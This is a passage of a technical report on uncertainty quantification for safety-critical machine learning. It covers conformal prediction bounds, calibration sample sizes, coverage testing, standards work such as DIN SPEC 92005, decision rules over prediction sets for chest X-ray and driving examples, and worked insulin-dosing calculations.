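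(L₁(m) + … + Lₙ(m) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

Here Lᵢ(m) is the loss on calibration case i with margin m, and B is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new case's unknown loss. Replacing B with the true loss could only lower the sum, so the margin is at least as large as the one the designer would choose if all n + 1 losses were known. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new case is no more than the target.

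Suppose the loss is how far glucose falls below the bound, in mg/dL, capped at 50, and the target average loss is 1. With 199 calibration cases, the losses can total at most 200 × 1 − 50 = 150. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, the margin is about 19 mg/dL, compared with 25 for the 95% bound. About one outcome in ten then falls below the bound, usually by a small amount. If the loss is instead 1 for any miss and 0 otherwise, with a target of 5%, the formula allows nine misses among the 199 cases and gives the 190th smallest error again.

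Risk control requires a loss that never rises as the margin grows. The newsvendor's loss can rise, because a larger margin reduces overdoses but increases underdoses. Risk control can therefore limit the harm from low glucose but cannot balance it against the harm from high glucose.

### Intervals without a correction

Other methods produce intervals directly from a model. A Bayesian model combines prior assumptions with the data and gives a probability for each possible outcome. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and the spread of their forecasts indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Quantile regression predicts the quantiles that form the ends of the interval. Each can work well, but the coverage is correct only if the model's assumptions hold or its predicted quantiles match the true ones.

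Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, note that ensembles typically approximate epistemic uncertainty, which leaves out the noise in the outcome itself. Suppose an ensemble's forecasts differ with a standard deviation of 3 mg/dL, while the actual errors have a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL. A 90% interval based on the spread of the forecasts alone would then contain about 26% of outcomes. State-of-the-art methods often reduce this undercoverage by combining an ensemble with a separate estimate of the noise.

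The blood pressure results are a recent example of how far off uncorrected quantile regression can be. Shen and colleagues say that their model alone tends to produce overconfident intervals. They don't give its coverage, but as a rough estimate from the corrections and the spread of the errors, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes probably contained between 83% and 89%. At 83%, there would be 70% more misses than intended. The core-temperature study found a far larger shortfall in coverage for one of its two methods.

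Designers can combine these methods with conformal prediction. They can divide each calibration error by the uncertainty that a Bayesian model or ensemble estimated for that case, take the k-th smallest ratio, and multiply it by the estimated uncertainty of the new case. The bounds then vary with the estimated uncertainty and keep the conformal guarantee.

### How much calibration data a bound needs

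A small miss rate requires a large calibration set. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is greater than n, the required rank is higher than that of the largest error, and only an infinite bound has the guarantee. A finite bound therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 99 for a miss rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With that minimum number of cases, the bound equals the largest error, so one faulty sensor reading can determine it.

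These minimums guarantee the stated coverage only on average across possible calibration sets, and a manufacturer usually has just one. As *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains, the true coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution if the cases are independent and no two errors are equal. For the glucose bound, this is Beta(190, 10), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below 95%. About one in twenty gives a coverage below 92.2%, so more than 7.8% of outcomes fall below the bound instead of the intended 5%.

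A designer can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a larger error from the list. Using the 195th smallest of the 199 errors instead of the 190th gives a 97% chance that true coverage is at least 95%. With the same bell curve, the margin rises from about 25 to about 29 mg/dL. The resulting bound is one of Wilks's tolerance limits, and Lee and colleagues used the same idea for the stricter of their two cruise-control bounds.

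| Miss rate allowed | Cases needed for average coverage | Cases needed for 95% confidence in the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The extra confidence triples the minimum amount of data. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) recommends stating the two probabilities separately, one for the data collection and one for the system in use. For the glucose bound built from the 195th error, a manufacturer would report 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes stay above the bound, rather than calling it "95% reliable", which could refer to either probability.

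### Testing coverage before release

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the data, so a developer should also test the bounds on cases not used for fitting or calibration. The developer must set the criteria for passing before running the test. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI systems, requires at least one measure of the quality of uncertainty estimates, with target values. Sicking and colleagues recommend starting with the application's broad requirements, such as defensive driving, and turning them into numerical criteria before choosing a method.

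For coverage, the developer counts the misses among N test cases and calculates an exact binomial upper bound on the true miss rate. With m misses, this bound is the rate p at which m or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

P(at most m misses in N cases, each with probability p) = 0.05.

With 40 misses in 1,000 independent cases, the observed miss rate is 4.0%, but the upper confidence bound is 5.2%, so the test does not show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%. To pass, the developer needs 38 or fewer misses. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would pass only about 4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time. Developers who expect this test should therefore design their bounds for a miss rate below 5%.

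A sound method can also fail a small test by chance. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) gives the distribution of observed coverage, which reflects random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. For a 95% method with 199 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 92% would not be unusual.

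A calibration curve extends the test to other levels by plotting observed coverage against stated coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence and points below it overconfidence. For a pump, the developer should draw the curve for the lower bound alone, since the dangerous misses are true values that fall below that bound.

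#### Subgroups and danger zones

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a person-detection system whose confidence estimates are too high for people in bright clothes, but which still meets its overall target. Testing each group separately can reveal such a fault. In the earlier example of hard exercise, 1,000 test forecasts would include about 107 from the hours after exercise, and about 32 of those would be misses. A true miss rate of 5% in that group could not plausibly produce that many misses.

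Showing that a group is well covered takes more data than finding a large fault. To establish a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 59 cases from the group with no misses, or 93 cases with one miss. Testing many groups also creates more chances for error. If the bounds were slightly inadequate in each of 20 groups, about one could still pass by luck.

If a group fails the coverage test, the developer can give it a separate calibration set, and the coverage guarantee then applies within that group. This works for groups chosen in advance, such as children or night driving, but not for every combination of circumstances. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every continuous distribution. A particular combination of inputs may never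 occur twice, so there may be no past cases to compare it with.

Danger zones need a different kind of test because a bound can have good overall coverage and still miss every dangerous outcome. Suppose the forecast is always 100 mg/dL and errors follow the same bell curve. The 95% lower bound is then about 75, and glucose falls below 70, into hypoglycemia, on 2.3% of occasions. Those values are all below 75 too, so the bound covers 95% of outcomes overall but none of the hypoglycemic ones.

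This is not a flaw in the calibration, because nobody knows in advance which cases will end low. A developer can reasonably expect 95% coverage among cases with a low forecast, but not among cases with a low outcome. For low outcomes, the useful figure is the share of hypoglycemic episodes in which the bound stayed above 70, because a pump acting on the bound would have had no warning of them. For a car, it is the share of dangerously short gaps that the bound did not predict. Sicking and colleagues recommend choosing test data with extra weight on safety-critical situations and on the edges of the training data. Results from such a sample do not estimate the overall miss rate, so the developer also needs a representative test set.

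#### Width and the interval score

Developers also report the average width of the intervals and how it varies between groups. The interval score combines coverage and width in one number, and lower is better:

score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval).

A 90% interval from 65 to 115 mg/dL scores 50, its width, if it contains the outcome. If glucose falls to 60, the score is 50 + 20 × 5, or 150. An interval has the lowest average score when its ends are the true α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. Similarly, a one-sided bound has the lowest average pinball loss when it is the true quantile at the chosen level.

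The score also penalizes Bob's trick in Min and colleagues' example of the two doctors. Suppose recovery times are spread evenly from zero to four years for 60% of patients, from four to five for 20%, and from five to six for the rest. At the 60% level, Alice's average score is 6.0 and Bob's is 8.1. Lower scores are better, so the score correctly ranks Alice as the better forecaster.

### When failures are too rare to count

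If a test finds no failures at all, the exact binomial bound has a simple form. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a pump delivers 1,000 doses without a serious overdose, the 95% upper bound on the overdose rate is about 0.3%, or one in 333. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is therefore weak evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

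Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the true rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

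A larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about 46 days. But the calculation assumes a constant death rate, which a software update may change. Miles driven by the old version are then only indirect evidence about the new one's death rate.

Coverage is much quicker to test because every forecast counts as a trial, and a car makes many forecasts a second (although forecasts close together in time are not independent). But high coverage doesn't establish a low death rate. If a car issues ten 95% bounds a second, an outcome will fall outside its bound every two seconds on average. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how far outside it falls and what the car does next, so a developer needs evidence about both the bounds and how the complete system behaves.

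### DIN SPEC 92005 and the project that follows it

DIN (2024), the German standards institute, offers DIN SPEC 92005, a free 46-page guide to uncertainty quantification in machine learning. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* (2024) describes the guide as a compilation of common terms, sources of uncertainty, methods and requirements, with examples of how to implement them. In that article, Michael Kläs, deputy chairman of the consortium that wrote the guide, calls it a major step and admits that he is "somewhat biased".

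DIN groups the requirements and recommendations under twelve headings, including statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, situation awareness, integration into the larger system, and results that people can understand. An annex covers measures of calibration, including reliability diagrams, and methods for correcting a model's estimates after training. The worked examples are a drone landing and traffic sign recognition.

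The document does not specify how good the bounds for a pump or a car must be. DIN excludes from the document's scope the uncertainty criteria necessary for safety functions and health protection, such as detecting people in a hazardous area. The exclusion also covers assistance systems. A manufacturer can use the document to organize its work and describe its methods, but must justify the miss rate and the confidence level in some other way.

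A similar international document is now in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, lists an IEC proposal titled *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. The proposal arranges its clauses and annexes in the same way as DIN SPEC 92005, from terminology in clause 3 to requirements in clause 7. The listing does not name the German document, but the match strongly suggests that the proposal was based on it. The proposers argue that existing AI standards don't treat uncertainty quantification in detail and that users need objectively verifiable criteria.

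The proposal has since become a formal project, ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024). ISO/IEC registered it on August 6, 2024, as a planned Technical Specification, a type of document for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard. ISO/IEC assigned it to a joint working group on functional safety and AI systems, which brings it closer to safety engineering than the German document's scope would suggest.

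Progress has been slow. The latest stage ISO/IEC lists for the project is 20.00, which marks a newly registered project. In September 2025, more than a year after registration, the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for AI standards, still listed the committee draft, the ballot and publication among the working group's 36-month goals. If the committee meets those goals, the specification should appear by about September 2028.

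## Choosing a rule that turns bounds into an action

A prediction set lists the outcomes to prepare for, but a pump or a car still needs a rule for choosing an action. When only one direction is dangerous, the device can treat the worse bound as the forecast. The choice is harder when each action suits one outcome but would cause harm under another, as often happens in medicine.

Kiyani and colleagues studied the harder case with chest X-rays, using four possible conditions and four possible actions. They gave each combination of condition and action a utility, a score from 0 to 10 for how good the result is. In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) subtracted these scores from 10 to get losses, and made a second version with tenfold penalties for serious mistakes. Where a cell below has two numbers, the second comes from that version.

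| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Further testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 / 100 | 0 | 7 / 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 / 100 | 7 / 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity (a cloudy area) | 9 / 90 | 6 / 60 | 6 / 60 | 0 |

### Five rules for one patient

Suppose a model gives a patient a 96% chance of pneumonia, 2% of COVID-19, 1% of lung opacity and 1% of being normal, and the tenfold penalties apply. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y.

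#### Best response

The best response is the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast probabilities p:

minimize Σ p(y) · ℓ(a, y).

Antibiotics have an expected loss of 0.02 × 70 + 0.01 × 60 + 0.01 × 8, or 2.08. Testing has 2.98, so the best response is antibiotics. (The newsvendor quantile is the best response when loss is proportional to the size of the error.)

This rule needs calibrated probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof that, with calibrated probabilities, the rule has the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only the forecast. Among patients with the same forecast, the four conditions occur at the forecast rates, so the calculated expected loss is the group's true average loss. Choosing the treatment with the lowest expected loss for each group therefore gives the lowest average loss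 overall. But a model that gave every patient the hospital's overall rates would also be perfectly calibrated, and every patient would get the same treatment.

Full calibration is also hard to check because it concerns every combination of probabilities the model might output. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that best response still has the best worst-case outcome under a weaker condition. For each action, the average forecast must match the actual frequencies among the patients for whom that action is the best response. With four actions, a developer has only four groups to check.

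Conformal methods can supply the probabilities too. *Conformal Predictive Decision Making* (Lanngren, Toremark and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) compares this approach with Bayesian and point-forecast rules on synthetic data. The inductive version, which calibrates on held-out data, consistently beat both. The online version, which updates as cases arrive, generally did worse than both, although it showed signs of handling noisy data and lopsided utilities better.

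#### Chance constraint

A chance constraint sets a limit r on the loss and requires

P(ℓ(a, Y) ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α.

An insulin pump might be required to keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with 95% probability. A dose meets this constraint if its valid 95% lower bound on glucose is at least 70. Several doses may meet it, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one with the lowest expected loss.

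For the X-ray patient, let r be 10. Antibiotics lead to a loss above 10 only if the patient has COVID-19 or lung opacity, and the probability of this is 3%. With α = 5%, the constraint allows antibiotics, which also have the lowest expected loss. With α = 1%, it allows only testing.

#### Max-min

The max-min rule chooses the action whose worst result over the prediction set C is least bad. In terms of losses, it is

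minimize (largest ℓ(a, y) for y in C).

The worst-case rule needs a set with known coverage, but no probabilities for the outcomes inside. Whenever the outcome is in the set, the loss can't exceed the worst loss in the set, so this limit holds with probability at least 1 − α. For this patient, the set {Pneumonia} has 96% coverage, and the rule chooses antibiotics, which guarantees a loss of zero with probability at least 95%.

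When both directions do harm, the max-min dose lies inside the interval instead of at one end. In the earlier insulin example, the need had a mean of 5 units and a standard deviation of 1.5, and an excess unit was nine times as harmful as a missing one. The 90% interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 units. The worst losses on the two sides are equal one tenth of the way up the interval, at 3.0 units, which is close to the newsvendor dose of 3.1. Raising the coverage level to 99% leaves the newsvendor dose unchanged but lowers the max-min dose to 1.9 units, even though the relative harm of the two errors is the same.

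#### Conditional value at risk

The lowest loss limit that an action meets with probability 1 − α is its value at risk. As Simeone points out, this controls how often failures happen but not how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the standard formula, in which L is the loss:

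CVaR = minimum over v of { v + (1/α) · E[max(L − v, 0)] }.

With data, the estimate is the average of the largest losses. For 1,000 cases and α = 1%, it uses only ten of them.

For the patient above, antibiotics have a value at risk of zero at the 5% level but a CVaR of 41.6, because the worst 5% of outcomes include COVID-19 and lung opacity. Testing has a CVaR of 3.6, so it is the better choice under this rule.

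But CVaR depends on the tail of the distribution, where estimates are worst. Löhr and colleagues showed this in a simple driving task. A short route crossed three hazardous squares and ended in a crash on about 27% of drives, yet it had a higher average reward than a safe detour. The driving program planned from a fixed dataset with few observations of the hazardous squares. If the data contained no crash, the program estimated the crash probability as zero, and minimizing CVaR sent the car through the hazardous squares. If the three squares are equally dangerous, each crossing has about a 10% chance of a crash, so ten observed crossings of one square would include no crash 35% of the time.

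A second program used a range of plausible crash probabilities instead of one estimate and minimized CVaR under the worst of them. After ten crossings without a crash, for example, the exact binomial bound from the previous section still allows a crash probability of 26%. The program never crashed, no matter how few observations it had.

#### Worst-case expected loss

This idea extends to expected loss. The rule is

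minimize (largest expected loss under any distribution q in Q),

where Q is the set of distributions that the data haven't ruled out. Simeone gives one way to build Q. With n past cases that had the same observation, and K possible outcomes, the true probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by a total shift of at most

√((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the patient's probabilities are frequencies from 1,000 past patients with the same observation. For δ = 5%, up to 5.4 percentage points of probability may belong elsewhere. If they all move from pneumonia to COVID-19, the expected loss of antibiotics rises from 2.08 to 5.84. The worst shift for testing raises its expected loss only from 2.98 to 3.19, so the rule chooses testing.

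A prediction set can replace these frequencies. Q then contains every distribution that assigns the set a probability of at least 1 − α.

| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees | Choice at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Calibrated probabilities | Lowest average loss of any rule using only the forecast | Antibiotics |
| Chance constraint | Probability of exceeding a limit, or a valid bound | Loss within the limit with probability 1 − α | Antibiotics |
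| Max-min | Prediction set with known coverage | Loss no higher than the worst in the set, with probability 1 − α | Antibiotics |
| CVaR | Probabilities that are accurate in the tail | Lowest average loss over the worst α share | Testing |
| Worst-case expected loss | A set of plausible distributions, or a prediction set | An upper limit on average loss | Testing |

The rules in the first three rows allow a 3% chance of a loss of 60 or more. Best response allows it because the average loss is still low, and the other two don't count it because 3% is less than α.

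### When prediction sets are all the information needed

Max-min ignores the probabilities of the outcomes inside the set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that it is still optimal for someone who wants a utility guaranteed with probability 1 − α, provided that the set is designed for that purpose.

Any policy that assigns each case an action and a minimum utility, and achieves that minimum with probability at least 1 − α, can be converted into prediction sets. The set for each case contains every outcome for which the chosen action yields at least the minimum utility, so its coverage equals the probability that the policy achieves the minimum. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case utility over this set (the max-min rule) guarantees at least as much utility as the original policy did. The best possible policy therefore has an equivalent prediction set, even if its designer started with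 the full distribution.

For α below 0.5, max-min is also the best rule when the decision-maker has only a prediction set. The true outcome might always be the worst one in the set, so no other rule can guarantee a better result.

#### Risk-Averse Calibration

The theorem doesn't apply to every set with the right coverage, because a set designed to be small may be a poor guide to action. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), which builds the sets around the utilities:

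1. For each case and each coverage level t, use the model's probabilities to find the action with the highest utility that it can guarantee with probability t.
2. Choose t for each case by maximizing guaranteed utility + β · t. The number β is a reward for coverage and is the same for all cases.
3. Use the calibration set to find the smallest β at which the sets reach average coverage of 1 − α. To count the new case as well, repeat this for each outcome it might have.
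4. Put together the set of outcomes that pass, and apply the max-min rule to it.

For exchangeable cases, RAC has the usual marginal guarantee, and a better model raises the utility that it can promise.

Step 2 gives more coverage to some cases than to others. Suppose half of all patients have a 99% chance of pneumonia and the other half have an 82% chance, with COVID-19 as the only alternative. If every patient needed 90% coverage, the second group would need both conditions in their sets and would get further tests. RAC needs only 90% coverage on average, so it can give everyone the set {Pneumonia}, which has 90.5% coverage, and all patients get antibiotics. This raises the average guarantee, but 18% of the second group get the wrong treatment, which a hospital might well refuse to accept. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to separate guarantees for groups chosen in advance,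 which would prevent this outcome if the hospital had chosen the second group.

#### The first X-ray results

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, using 70% of the images for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They fine-tuned an existing image classifier and compared RAC with best response and with the max-min rule applied to three other kinds of conformal set. RAC gave a higher utility guarantee than the other conformal methods at every α and also had higher average utility.

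Best response had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. RAC at α = 0.02 reduced this share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second test on film recommendations, RAC at α = 0.05 reduced the number of badly rated films recommended by 75% and average utility by 15%.

The COVID-19 figure is weaker evidence against best response than it appears, because the original losses favored doing nothing. Consider a patient with a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of having COVID-19. With those losses, no action has an expected loss of 4.0, testing 4.4 and quarantine 4.8. Best response chooses no action because the loss for needless testing is more than half the loss for an untreated infection. With the tenfold penalties, no action has an expected loss of 40, and best response chooses testing.

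Kiyani and colleagues generated the utilities with ChatGPT and presented them as a proof of concept, not a clinical standard. The experiment shows how the rules differ under only one set of utilities. A hospital that considers missed infections catastrophic should correct the utilities before choosing a rule.

### Counting the outcomes outside the set

Max-min gives no weight to outcomes outside the set. Someone who cares about average loss can't ignore them, because a 5% chance of a loss of 70 adds 3.5 to the average. Wang and Dobriban therefore look for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. They show that this worst case is

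L = worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside, if positive).

To prove this, suppose the set has probability q, where q is between 1 − α and 1. The expected loss is at most q × (worst loss inside) + (1 − q) × (worst loss outside). This bound is linear in q, so it is largest at q = 1 or q = 1 − α. The larger of these two values is L, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome inside the set and the worst outcome outside it reaches L.

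With α = 0 the formula reduces to max-min. For larger α the two rules can choose different actions. Take the set {Pneumonia} and the tenfold penalties:

- Antibiotics have a loss of 0 inside the set and at most 70 outside it, so L = 70α.
- Testing has a loss of 3 inside and at most 6 outside, so L = 3 + 3α.

Max-min chooses antibiotics at every α, but Wang and Dobriban's rule switches to testing when 70α exceeds 3 + 3α, or when α is above 3/67 (about 0.045). For the set {Normal}, no action has L = 100α and testing has L = 6, so the rule switches from no action to testing at α = 0.06. For {COVID-19}, it switches from quarantine to testing at about 0.03.

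With the original losses, the same three switches occur at α = 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. No hospital would use a prediction set with 50% miscoverage, so the two rules agree in practice.

Both rules also select testing for every set with two or more conditions. With the tenfold penalties, Wang and Dobriban's rule therefore selects testing for every patient once α is above 0.06. This is sensible if the doctor knows only a prediction set with 6% miscoverage, but it makes the X-ray useless. A smaller α would be a better remedy where there are enough data to support it.

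#### Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction

Wang and Dobriban also design the sets to suit their rule. Their algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), follows the same steps as RAC but scores each action by

t × (the loss it stays within with probability t) + (1 − t) × (its largest possible loss).

The added term penalizes actions that could end in disaster, even if the disaster is outside the set.

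ROCP guarantees only marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all cases, but the theorem behind the rule assumes coverage for each kind of case. This difference can change the decision. Suppose the overall miss rate α is 0.05, but 10% of patients with the set {Normal} are ill. Under the formula, doing nothing has a worst-case expected loss of 5, less than the 6 for testing. At the true miss rate for these patients, that loss is 10, so the doctor should order the tests.

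The formula also depends heavily on the largest possible loss. That is manageable with four conditions, but it is a problem for a car, because the outcomes outside the set nearly always include a fatal one.

### The X-ray and driving experiments

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the same database and proportions, averaging over 20 random splits. Their baselines were RAC, best response on a calibrated model, and three standard conformal methods, each paired with both max-min and their own rule. For each serious condition, they counted a critical mistake when a patient who had it received the worst possible action.

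With the original losses, ROCP and RAC had similar worst-case expected losses. ROCP had a slightly higher average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes. Best response had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes. On the standard conformal sets, the two action rules performed almost identically, as expected from the switching points above.

With the tenfold penalties, RAC's average loss and worst-case expected loss both rose sharply as α grew. ROCP stayed stable, nearly matched best response on average loss, and made almost no critical mistakes. On the standard conformal sets, Wang and Dobriban's rule consistently beat max-min from α = 0.05 upward. Part of its advantage comes from sending nearly everyone for tests, which is never a critical mistake in this table.

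Their driving experiment used BDD100K, a collection of road images. Each image had three yes-or-no labels for whether something was close ahead, on the left or on the right. An object detector supplied the probabilities, and the car could keep going, stop, or move left or right:

| Action | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keep going | 60 if the space ahead is occupied, otherwise 0 |
| Move left or right | 3, plus 2 if the space ahead was clear, plus 60 if that side is occupied |
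| Stop | 6 if the space ahead is clear, 2 if it is occupied |

ROCP matched or beat all the baselines on average loss and worst-case expected loss at every α. It also made fewer critical mistakes than RAC in hazardous situations. RAC's average loss began to rise at an α of about 0.03. On the standard conformal sets, Wang and Dobriban's rule beat max-min from about the same α.

Max-min can go wrong here. Suppose both sides are clear in every scenario in the set, but the space ahead is occupied in some and empty in others. Within the set, the worst loss is 5 for moving left and 6 for stopping, so max-min moves left. If the set is wrong and a vehicle is on the left, the loss can reach 65. Wang and Dobriban's rule gives moving left L = 5 + 60α and stopping L = 6, so it stops whenever α is above about 0.017.

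The same rule would stop even when the road is clear according to the set if α is above 0.10, because 60α then exceeds 6. If the loss from a collision were 10,000 instead of 60, the rule would do this above α = 0.0006, and a conformal set at that level needs at least 1,666 calibration cases. With realistic collision losses, a designer therefore needs either very high coverage or actions that remain tolerable when the set misses the true outcome.

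Wang and Dobriban call the experiment a toy, and it leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. It measures closeness by an object's size and position in a single image and doesn't include speed. The driver makes only one decision, with no later chance to brake, and stopping never causes a rear-end collision.

### Why coverage can demand too much caution

An outcome can fall outside the prediction set without causing harm. Suppose an insulin pump uses a two-sided 90% interval for glucose, glucose falls above and below it equally often, and only low glucose matters. The misses above the interval are then harmless, so the patient is protected 95% of the time. Coverage of 90% is therefore sufficient but not necessary for 90% protection.

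*Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap can be much larger with several uncertain quantities. In an investment example with two assets, a set with 90% coverage led to a decision whose loss stayed within its promised limit 98% of the time. A set with only 56% coverage was enough to keep the loss within the limit 90% of the time. Using that set lowered the promised limit from 1.93 to 1.25 and the decision's loss from 0.32 to 0.17.

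Their method imposes the chance constraint directly. It adjusts the shape and size of the set to minimize the average promised limit, while requiring the loss to stay within the limit in at least 1 − α of the training cases. It then uses held-out data to rescale the set, which restores an exact guarantee for exchangeable cases.

Hu and colleagues tested the first part of the method on daily returns of US stocks from 2012 to 2020, choosing 15 at random from a pool of 64 in each run. The target was to keep the promise 90% of the time. The table compares their method with standard conformal sets of the same shape:

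| Method | Promise kept | Promised limit on daily loss | Average daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, box-shaped set | 99.9% | 3.79% | 0.051% |
| Direct constraint, box-shaped set | 90.9% | 1.16% | 0.055% |
| Coverage, elliptical set | 99.9% | 6.35% | 0.069% |
| Direct constraint, elliptical set | 90.8% | 1.03% | 0.077% |

The guaranteed limits fell by more than two thirds while the actual gains improved only slightly, so most of the benefit in this test was a more realistic guarantee. A battery-charging test had similar results, but Hu and colleagues did not test the method on medical or driving decisions.

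These results are consistent with Kiyani and colleagues' proof that requiring coverage does not worsen decisions, because the proof allows sets of any shape, tailored to the utilities. Hu and colleagues reach the same optimum with such sets. The excess caution arises when a designer restricts the set to a box or an ellipse, or builds it without regard to the decision. Designers usually do so when actions are continuous, as with insulin doses, because finding the ideal set is then generally intractable.

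Excess caution can still be useful. If a pump's designers aim to avoid low glucose on 95% of occasions and the pump achieves 99%, the extra margin may offset the effects of a faulty sensor or a change in the patient. Switching to a direct constraint at 95% would raise the frequency of low glucose from 1% of occasions to 5%, so designers who switch should also reconsider the target.

#### Choosing the level of caution

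Someone still has to choose α for all these methods. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, note that people often choose it ad hoc. For a family of cautious policies, they estimate both the miscoverage rate and the regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best decision in hindsight. A designer can then see how much regret each step toward safety adds before choosing a level. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) offers a version that starts from a performance target instead of a coverage level, and it identifies when both approaches give the same trade-offs.

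A hospital may also want to check a decision that a doctor has already made. *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu, 2025) gives a method for calculating a lower bound on the probability that a given decision will be optimal or nearly optimal. The method finds the set of outcomes for which the decision is good enough, simulates possible outcomes, and fits conformal regions inside that set.

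The choice of action depends on what counts as nearly optimal. For the patient with a 96% chance of pneumonia, antibiotics are the best action with probability 96%, and testing is the best with probability only 1%. If a loss within 3 points of the best is acceptable, antibiotics are still acceptable with probability 96%, but testing is acceptable with probability 99%.

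## Dosing insulin on the lower bound of a glucose forecast

Before each dose, an automated insulin dosing system forecasts glucose over the next 30 to 120 minutes from recent sensor readings, and often from records of insulin and meals. The system cannot take back a dose, and the insulin takes time to act. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) cites a study in which insulin in the blood peaked 60 minutes after a dose under the skin. If glucose falls faster than expected during that hour, the pump can stop further delivery, but the earlier dose keeps working and the patient may have to eat. Meals and exercise add to the forecast error because the pump may have no record of them until they change the sensor readings.

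Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested forecasting models on records from four clinical trials. Typical errors one hour ahead ranged from 22 to 35 mg/dL, well above the 15 to 16 in MetaboNet-Bench. Errors were lowest in a trial of people aged 14 to 71 and highest in a trial of children aged 6 to 13. Assuming that glucose would stay at its current value gave errors of 28 to 38 mg/dL, and the best model in each trial reduced these errors by only about a fifth.

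### A worked correction dose

Suppose glucose is steady at 150 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 100 mg/dL. The dose based on the point forecast is then (150 − 100)/50 = 1.0 unit.

A cautious pump also requires the 95% lower bound on glucose after the dose to be at least 70. If this bound lies m mg/dL below the forecast, the dose u must satisfy

150 − 50u − m ≥ 70, so that u ≤ (80 − m)/50.

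The pump gives the smaller of the two doses. It gives the full unit when the error margin is 30 or less, 0.8 unit when the margin is 40, 0.4 unit when it is 60, and no insulin when it is 80 or more.

If errors follow a bell curve, margins of 40 and 60 mg/dL correspond to standard deviations of about 24 and 36 mg/dL. These are roughly the one-hour errors that Namazi and Shakeri found for the older group and the children.

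| Margin (mg/dL) | Rule | Dose | Expected glucose | Chance of ending below 70 | Chance of ending above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Point forecast | 1.0 unit | 100 | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 40 | Lower bound | 0.8 unit | 110 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 60 | Point forecast | 1.0 unit | 100 | 21% | 1.4% |
| 60 | Lower bound | 0.4 unit | 130 | 5% | 8.5% |

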